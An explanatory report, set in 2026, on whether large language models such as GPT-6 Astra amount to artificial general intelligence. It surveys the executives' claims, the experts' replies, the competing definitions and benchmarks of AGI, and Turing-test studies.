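# Whether current large language models are close to artificial general intelligence, and how their abilities compare with animal minds

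## Large language models and the claim that AGI has arrived

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers first train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions and solve tasks. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on LLMs, as do newer "agents" that operate a computer for a user. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability, though people disagree about where the threshold lies. In September 2026, two executives, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Within two weeks, some researchers had replied that they doubted the claim, and others that it was too vague to test.

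### How a language model works

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris". To produce an answer, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

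The probabilities depend on the network's weights, many billions of numbers that start out random. In the first stage of training, a program feeds the network passages from a huge collection of web pages, books and code, and penalises its predictions. For a passage of tokens x₁, x₂, and so on, the penalty is

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which adds up, token by token, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. If the network gave that token a probability of 0.9, the cost is about 0.1. If it gave it 0.01, the cost is about 4.6. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and does this again over trillions of tokens. Nobody writes grammar or geography into the network by hand. Good prediction takes both, however, and as Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out, the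 task forces a model to acquire considerable knowledge of the world along with the grammar.

After this stage, a network only continues text, so it may follow a question with five more, as an exam paper would. Developers therefore train it further to answer people. In one common method, human raters compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer the raters will prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the LLM's weights towards answers that score well. A later method rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, such as a sum with a known result or code that passes its tests. The model writes out its intermediate steps, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of steps that led to correct answers. The common remark that an LLM "just predicts the next word" accurately describes how it produces text but omits much of the training that shaped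 what it produces.

Developers normally freeze a model's weights when training ends. Conversations do not change the weights, although a company may use them to train a later model. Apart from what it learned in training, the model can use only what fits in its context window, the stretch of tokens it can process at once. The ynet article *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model behind the September claims, has a window of about 1.05 million tokens, enough for several long novels, and a training cutoff of 30 April 2026. Astra can use later news only if a person or a program puts it in the window.

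The program that does this is called the harness, and it supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory. The model writes a line in an agreed format that stands for an action, such as opening a file or clicking a button. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again, repeating until the job is finished or the budget runs out. A model running in this loop is called an agent. A harness can also save the model's notes to a file and load them the next day, which gives a system with frozen weights something like lasting memory.

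People disagree about whether notes count as learning. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning. Brockman thought it was a detail whether the memory is in the weights or in a scratchpad, as long as the system adapts to its user's needs. He said the scratchpad approach goes "unreasonably far".

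Most of the public evidence about models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. OSWorld 2.0, for instance, measures how well a model operates a computer. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent at about 40 minutes a task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent at 75 minutes. These are OpenAI's own figures. Scores also depend on the harness a model runs in. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 per cent when the harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move and 99.9 per cent when it kept the reasoning.

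### From "sparks" to "the AGI era"

In March 2023 a team at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which describes experiments with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The team gave the model problems from mathematics, programming, medicine, law and psychology, and concluded that it could reasonably be viewed as an early, still incomplete AGI. Much of the evidence consisted of single examples, such as a request to draw a unicorn in code. The team tried to make these examples unlike anything in the training data, but could not inspect that data. It acknowledged that its approach was informal.

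Later that year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford made the claim without the qualifier "incomplete". They argued in the magazine *Noema* that AGI had already arrived, because LLMs could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas still holds this view. He told Musser in 2026 that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities in the process. The claim doesn't fit people well, since someone with brain damage can lose the use of words and still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that LLMs don't separate language from reasoning as cleanly.

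By January 2026, the heads of the leading laboratories were publicly disagreeing about AGI. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the World Economic Forum that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI. In his view, they lacked the ability to learn from a few examples and to learn continuously, and needed better long-term memory, reasoning and planning. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, went further and said that LLMs would never reach humanlike intelligence because they cannot predict the consequences of actions in the physical world. LeCun also has a stake in the question, as his new company is building an alternative to LLMs. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said at the same forum that models would do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years.

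In February, *Nature* published a comment arguing that current models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. In March, Huang first declared that AGI had arrived, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. That spring, Brockman still spoke of AGI as something to come, telling Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models were "going to go to AGI".

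OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, describes a model that works directly inside ordinary software. In OpenAI's demonstrations and examples, it formatted a legal contract, drafted a tax return and laid out a circuit board. At the press briefing, Brockman said that people might one day look back on this model as the moment AGI was created. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*, drawing on a report in The Verge, quotes his most direct statement: "For me personally, I do think we're there".

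Brockman hedged this claim heavily, and it was a personal judgement about a period, with no test for AGI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report from the same briefing in which he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said that the term no longer had any contractual effect, as it once had in the company's agreement with Microsoft, and that it was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In the Stratechery interview, which he gave before the launch, he would not commit himself to a particular model, saying that the previous one, Astra or the next might be the one to cross most people's threshold. Business Standard observes that OpenAI's launch materials make no formal claim of AGI.

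Huang was blunter over the following weekend, writing on social media that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). The same post mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia processors behind Astra and the 400,000 still to come. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* adds that he had recently said AGI did not matter. His post is weak evidence about what Astra can do, because he was congratulating a large Nvidia customer and had already announced AGI's arrival six months earlier.

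### The replies, and the claims of November

In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argued that a high benchmark score shows strong performance on that benchmark but cannot by itself show that a system belongs to a different category of intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3 and had just measured Astra's most striking result, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

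A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which publishes research on AGI, reviewed the public evidence in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It found that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and added that no generally accepted test exists. In his answer to Huang, the psychologist and critic Gary Marcus pointed to a test he had set out earlier with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, in which success on at least eight of ten quite different tasks would count as strong evidence of generality.

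Two researchers who were using the term AGI long before the companies adopted it also had doubts. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet, and would learn better than people do from far less reading. Ben Goertzel, who had been working with Astra, found that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Information Age reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

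By November the debate had shifted to superintelligence, or ability well beyond the human level. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The proof ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step. Inc. Russia reported that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had completed a series of independent technical checks by 27 November and that the proof passed all the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not yet recognised the proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists several other results from the same ten days, including proposals in fundamental physics. It adds that people still set the agenda,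 supplied the initial strategies and had to interpret the results.

Elon Musk responded to the Riemann announcement by declaring that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he named no model and gave no specific evidence. In a reply reported in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), LeCun wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, whereas no car drives itself in all conditions despite billions of hours of training data, and no robot comes close to an eight-year-old. He added, "And let's not talk about cats." One reader fairly objected that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training, a common problem when comparing learners with different histories.

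Altman told a conference in Abu Dhabi that month that during 2026 AI had gone from being mostly less smart than the best scientists to mostly smarter. Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени* reports that he gave no concrete evidence, and that prominent mathematicians had complained of having to check, without pay, the hundreds of results OpenAI had published. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was more cautious. He raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent, which implies he thinks AGI has not arrived yet. Inc. Russia is the only outlet found to report that figure.

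### Three questions in one dispute

Many of these people were answering different questions. Walsh and Johnson wanted to know whether Astra meets a definition of AGI. The answer depends on which definition one uses, how wide a range of abilities it requires and what counts as evidence.

In her report on the launch, Fried also questioned whether Astra could do such advanced work in the real world without critical errors. Her doubt concerns dependability, or how consistently a system succeeds when someone repeats a task, rewords it or makes it longer. Demonstrations and record scores provide little evidence of this.

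LeCun's comparison with cats bears on what kind of mind, if any, these models resemble. So does "An Alien Mind", an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published with the launch. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, he said in the essay that AI can only "simulate facets of human behaviour".

Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. A pocket calculator is reliable, but nobody thinks it is general or has a mind. A cat has some sort of mind but would not meet any definition of AGI now in use. A model might match people on a very wide range of tests, and so meet somebody's definition of AGI, yet still fail one time in ten at work that a competent clerk hardly ever gets wrong. Nobody could tell from its success rate whether it understands the words it produces.

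## What counts as artificial general intelligence

Whether GPT-6 Astra is an AGI depends on the definition, and definitions have multiplied since 1997. That year, Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" for systems that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and could take over almost any operation that needs a human mind. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Shane Legg independently coined the phrase in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel later published. The book's definition made no comparison with people, but required some self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to solve varied problems, including problems new to the system.

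Definitions of artificial general intelligence gradually dropped physical skill. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. A later test, often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, required a machine to make coffee in a stranger's home. But robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs. In the Scientific American article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that common definitions then narrowed to cognitive tasks, and later to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. LLMs do nearly all their work on computers, so they are much closer to meeting the narrower definition.

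### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". As Business Standard points out, this sets two conditions: the system must be good at many kinds of work, and it must do the work without a person directing every action. A model that produced excellent work in every field but needed someone to correct it at each step would meet only the first condition.

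Much of the definition's wording is ambiguous. "Humans" might mean average adults or people trained for the job, and a model that writes better code than most adults could still write worse code than most programmers. "Most" might refer to occupations, hours or wages, which give different answers because pay varies. The definition also doesn't exclude physical work. Nursing, cooking and building take up many working hours, so an AI without a body could meet the definition under one way of counting and fail under another.

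*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) objects to using money as the measure. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once treated AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit, but a product can bring in billions without being generally intelligent, as the iPhone has. An economic threshold also moves, because a job tends to pay less once machines do it cheaply, and the work they can't do becomes a larger share of what is still valuable.

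### Universal intelligence

Legg later worked with Marcus Hutter on a definition that isn't based on money or comparison with humans. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they condensed psychologists' definitions into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed this as a mathematical definition that applies to a person, an animal or a program.

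In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, somebody tosses two coins and the player guesses the number of heads, keeping both coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and switch guesses.

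An agent's universal intelligence is the sum of its expected rewards in all such environments, with more weight on the simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
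- E is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already reward this preference. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

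The measure sensibly gives specialized systems low scores. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would get a high reward in one environment and little in others, so its total would be very low. A crude program that only recorded which actions had led to reward after which observations would score higher, because it could exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

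Nobody can calculate the score, however, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. A practical test has to use approximations and a sample of environments. K also depends on the choice of reference computer. Legg and Hutter expect the difference to be small for reasonable choices, but a difference of ten bits would change an environment's weight about a thousandfold. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the measure's appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some merit, since the situations where people want an AI to succeed are not necessarily those with the shortest descriptions.

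Even an exact score would not settle the argument about AGI, because the scale does not specify a human-level score. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score, but suspected that the result might not be especially high, since much of the brain specialises in signals from human senses.

### Levels, percentiles and breadth

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind returned to comparing AI with people. They proposed the Levels of AGI, which grade a system's performance separately from its generality. Musser illustrates the difference with pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first LLMs, which were general but barely articulate.

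Level 0 is no AI. At level 1, "Emerging", a system equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person. "Competent" requires at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as narrow Virtuoso systems in its version of the table, and Virtuoso AGI as not yet achieved.

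The middle levels are harder to reach than they look because they compare a model only with "skilled adults". A model might read French contracts better than 95 per cent of all adults, most of whom know no French, and still read them worse than the median French lawyer.

The proposal classified ChatGPT as Emerging AGI, on the grounds that it matched unskilled people on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It did not specify which tasks to use, how many a system must perform to count as general rather than narrow, or how to establish the human level. Morris told Scientific American that choosing the tasks was still an active area of research. Without an agreed set of tasks, two people could rate the same model two levels apart.

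In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed a way to compare AI with people across ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Evaluators would give the AI and a large sample of people the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions, then calculate the percentage of people the AI outperforms in each faculty.

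Here the comparison group is adults with at least an upper secondary education, chosen to represent the population. They are much easier to beat than the skilled adults used for comparison in 2023, but exceeding their median in all ten faculties at once is still difficult. If the faculties varied independently, only about one person in a thousand would manage it (½ to the tenth power is 1/1,024). The real share is higher because the faculties are correlated, but an AI that passed would still have more even abilities than most people.

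Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for hypothetical systems. They think the available tests leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that existing benchmarks are not enough for a reliable assessment.

### Ten abilities and a score

Hendrycks and colleagues had already published scores. They define AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its cognitive skills. To measure this, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by grouping mental tests whose scores tend to rise and fall together. They derive ten abilities from the theory's broad abilities, each worth 10 points, and only a total of 100 counts as AGI.

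| Ability | An example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Algebra, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Inferring an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Putting a list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
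| Long-term memory storage | Recalling what a user said the day before | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Seeing which flat pattern won't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing a talk; hearing whether words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Drawing circles with a mouse against the clock | 3 | 3 |
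| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The result also depends on how the points within each ability are divided. Induction, for example, is worth four of the ten points for reasoning, and GPT-5 scored two of them. Avoiding invented facts is worth four of the ten points for retrieval, and neither model scored any of them. Speed is measured with ten one-point tests, and both models passed the ones for reading, writing and simple arithmetic.

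Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice. They warn that a system could score 90 with nothing for memory storage and still be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. Adding the points together is also a choice, and it greatly affects the result. Multiplying the ten scores instead, as in a geometric mean, would give GPT-5 a zero.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues excludes six physical or sensory domains from a standard list of sixteen. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure the mind separately from its sensors and limbs. Their example tasks are in English, and a score of 100 requires mastery of every tested area, so many university graduates would presumably score lower. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the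 definition leaves open whether performing well in response to prompts is enough to count as general intelligence.

The zero for memory storage raises a sharper disagreement about whether saved notes and document searches count as memory. Brockman would accept notes saved by a harness. Hendrycks and colleagues classify long context windows and searches of outside documents as "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a missing ability. They don't think such searches can replace memory that builds up with experience. Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system with its built-in tools, though they admit that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. A model with a good set of notes might therefore pass a memory test under Burnell's framework but get little credit under Hendrycks's.

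As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project site listed official scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 but no later model.

### GPT-6 Astra against the definitions

In September, the AGI Society compared Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence and found that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some of them. For the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, it found evidence only from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design.

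The Society also insisted on distinguishing between systems. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The proof is therefore evidence of what OpenAI can build, but only partly evidence of Astra's abilities.

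*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet that Marcus and Brundage made at the end of 2024 on one of the tests in the comparison. If a panel of judges decides that AI systems can perform at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

The ten tasks are these:

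1. Follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies without making things up.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
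8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, again with little or no help.
9. Make Nobel-level scientific discoveries, on the same condition.
10. Turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus's reaction to Astra. He wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded on any of the ten tasks, and he wanted to see whether Astra could make progress. The work on Navier–Stokes is relevant to the tenth task, but formalising one proof falls far short of handling arbitrary ones.

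Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. Very few people could win a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, let alone all three. The objection has only limited effect on the pass mark, because a system could fail two of those three tasks and still reach eight, provided it passed the third and everything else. Forrester also notes that Marcus, before turning to this harder list, helped develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard.

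The table applies each definition or test to Astra on the public evidence from the weeks after its launch.

| Definition or test | What it requires | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Autonomy, and better performance than people at most economically valuable work | **Not tested.** OpenAI reports 59.3% on a benchmark of office tasks and 41.4% on one of multi-step automation, but neither covers most paid work |
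| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | No pass mark | **Not tested.** Exact measurement is impossible |
| Levels of AGI: Emerging | At least the level of an unskilled person on a wide range of non-physical tasks | **Met**, since ChatGPT already qualified |
| Levels of AGI: Competent or higher | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | **Not tested.** No agreed set of tasks exists |
| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 100 points out of 100 | **Not tested.** GPT-5 scored 57 |
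| Ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | A profile at or above the human median in every faculty, as one possible mark | **Not tested** |
| Ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | At least eight out of ten | **Not tested** as a set. Marcus knew of no AI that had passed any |

No entry in the table is "not met", but this supports Brockman only weakly, because a model can't fail a test it hasn't taken. Marcus himself goes further. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports his view that Astra remains below conventional definitions of AGI, and that although it has advanced in areas such as programming, nobody has shown that it has the full range of required abilities. The claim that nobody has shown this is well founded. The claim that Astra falls below the definitions is a prediction about tests that had yet to take place, although GPT-5's profile makes it a reasonable one. Astra's best score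 on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't supply the missing evidence, since the foundation that runs the benchmark denies that a top score proves AGI.

### What "close" can mean

People who call AI "close" to AGI may mean a distance on a scale, a short list of missing abilities, or a number of years. These measures can differ widely, as the scores of Hendrycks and colleagues show. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher. At that rate, gaining the remaining 43 points would take about three and a half years, and AGI would arrive in early 2029.

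Extrapolating from past scores doesn't work for memory storage. Both models scored zero, so the trend line never reaches ten. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power however good the others are. On that view, a model with 90 points and no lasting memory could be further from AGI than one with 80 points and no serious weakness. A missing ability can also arrive suddenly. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term memory might come from an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. If such a module worked, it could add several points in a few months, but no one could predict when from the previous scores.

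Percentiles have a related problem. Moving from the 50th to the 90th percentile of skilled adults may take a small improvement in one field and a very large one in another, depending on how much skilled people differ in each. A model one level below Expert in both fields could therefore be much closer to Expert in one than in the other.

A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on how AGI is defined. In January 2025, the Metaculus forecasting page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed an 83 per cent chance that Marcus would win, based on 54 forecasts. That left a 17 per cent chance that AI would complete eight of the bet's ten tasks by the end of 2027. The same page showed a 96 per cent chance that AI would reach more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements before 2030. The later deadline explains part of the difference, but the lower threshold must also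 explain much of it. Someone who defined AGI by that lower threshold would have thought it nearly certain to arrive this decade.

Forecasts also varied by task. Forecasters gave AI a 99 per cent chance of reliably answering questions about a novel before 2030, and a 90 per cent chance of converting arbitrary proofs into a checkable form. *2025 in AI predictions* records a more doubtful near-term forecast from Marcus, who expected no single system to solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025.

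Definitions don't explain every difference between forecasts. Anthropic predicted what it calls "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines what the company meant. Anthropic's description is far more demanding than most definitions of AGI. It describes AI that is more skilled than the most capable humans, works independently on tasks lasting weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. A more demanding definition should by itself lead to a later date, so Anthropic's early date must come from a different view of how fast AI is improving. Comparing two forecast dates therefore shows the effect of the definition only when the same people made both forecasts.

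### Whether to drop the term

Shortly before Astra's launch, Sam Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Siegler concluded that a company loses nothing by announcing AGI, since nobody can agree on a definition.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik objects to the concept itself, telling Scientific American that "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." In her view, different problems require different abilities, and some abilities interfere with each other. For instance, the flexibility that helps young children learn quickly also makes them poor long-term planners. If she is right, a better test for AGI won't help, because there is no single ability to measure.

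The term also causes practical problems. Some government strategies and policies refer to AGI, and the computer scientist Pei Wang thinks no single regulation could fit all the definitions. Mitchell adds that names affect how people think about machines. When researchers met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to found the field, some preferred "complex information processing" to "artificial intelligence". She suspects that a similarly dull name for AGI would make people slower to think that a machine has a mind.

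One reply to Gopnik is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which many psychologists explain by a general factor called g. Legg and Hutter point out that such a factor is compatible with many separate abilities, because it can sit at the top of a hierarchy with the specialised abilities below. This argument supports the idea of general intelligence in people better than it supports the idea of AGI. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, so a high score in one of its abilities is a poor guide to the others.

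A stronger defence of the term treats generality as breadth, measured by counting the kinds of task on which a system reaches a stated human level. This doesn't depend on g, because it leaves open whether one underlying ability explains the results. The vagueness is then a fault in particular claims, and the people who make them could fix it by being more specific. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* asks them to state which domains count and with what weights, what memory the system may use, and how the results combine into a verdict.

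Hendrycks and colleagues offer a partial substitute for the term AGI by naming other milestones. For example, "recursive AI" could carry out all of AI research without human input, and "cyberwarfare AI" could run sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. Some of these might arrive before AGI and some after. They are more useful to a regulator than AGI because each identifies a particular danger to test for. But none of them covers breadth of ability, which is what Brockman claimed for Astra. He could have made that claim testable by naming the tasks, the people to compare Astra with, and the score that would prove him wrong.

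## The argument that current models are already generally intelligent

Seven months before OpenAI released Astra, four academics supplied the argument that Brockman left out. In "Does AI already have human-level intelligence?", a comment that *Nature* invited and published in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks explained what they meant by general intelligence and why they thought current models have it. Their fields include philosophy, machine learning and linguistics. The reasoning runs roughly like this:

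1. People have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence is sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Breadth means ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means strong performance in those domains.
3. We judge whether other people have it from their behaviour, without looking inside their heads.
4. Current models show as much breadth and depth as we ask of a person, and often more.
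5. Nothing about models justifies holding them to a stricter standard.

It follows that current LLMs have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues don't set an exact threshold for "sufficient" because they think any threshold would be arbitrary. They reason instead from clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it even though they are good at arithmetic.

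Much of the comment argues that some supposed requirements for general intelligence are unnecessary. In the university's account, Erika Johnson of UC San Diego explains that a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, master every field, work the way a human brain works, or exceed human ability. Individual people are not perfect, have not mastered every field, and do not exceed human ability. To argue that intelligence need not work as it does in humans, the comment points out that other species have abilities people lack, such as an octopus's separate control of its arms. Chen and colleagues also argue that false statements and slow learning do not rule out general intelligence, since people misremember things and some chess masters take ten years to reach that level.

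### Three tiers of evidence

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest, the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judged in February that the best models had reached the lower two tiers. Their argument doesn't depend on the superhuman tier, because hardly any person would reach it. The Riemann proof announced in November might count as evidence for that tier, although a mathematician worked on it with Claude.

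The name of the lowest tier comes from Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with hidden partners and tries to tell which is the machine. In March 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of UC San Diego (a different Bergen from the one who co-wrote the comment) reported that GPT-4.5 had passed the test. They used the three-party version, in which a judge talks to two hidden partners at the same time, as PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* describes. One partner was a person and the other a program, and after five minutes the judge had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 members of an online panel.

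Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56 per cent of the time. Both models had a persona prompt telling them to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* notes that the scores dropped sharply without it, with GPT-4.5's falling to 36 per cent. Of the two comparison systems Jones and Bergen ran without a persona, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 21 per cent and ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's own phrases into questions, scored 23 per cent.

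ELIZA's result is a reason not to read these percentages as a measure of intelligence. Judges took ELIZA for human about as often as GPT-4o, although ELIZA could only rephrase what they typed and GPT-4o could write working software. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing any of its weights, so judges were evidently responding in large part to manner. With that prompt, they picked the model over a person 73 per cent of the time. If the two had been indistinguishable, judges would have picked each about half the time, so they could apparently detect a difference but took it as a sign that the model was the human.

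*Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's criterion was whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often when one player was a machine as when one was a man pretending to be a woman. The five-minute limit and the 70 per cent figure come from his separate prediction about machines around the year 2000. Results also vary with the set-up. In an earlier online game, over 1.5 million players chatted with one partner at a time for two minutes, and those facing a bot identified it correctly 60 per cent of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model has since passed a three-party test in Finland, and adds that passing in one domain isn't conclusive.

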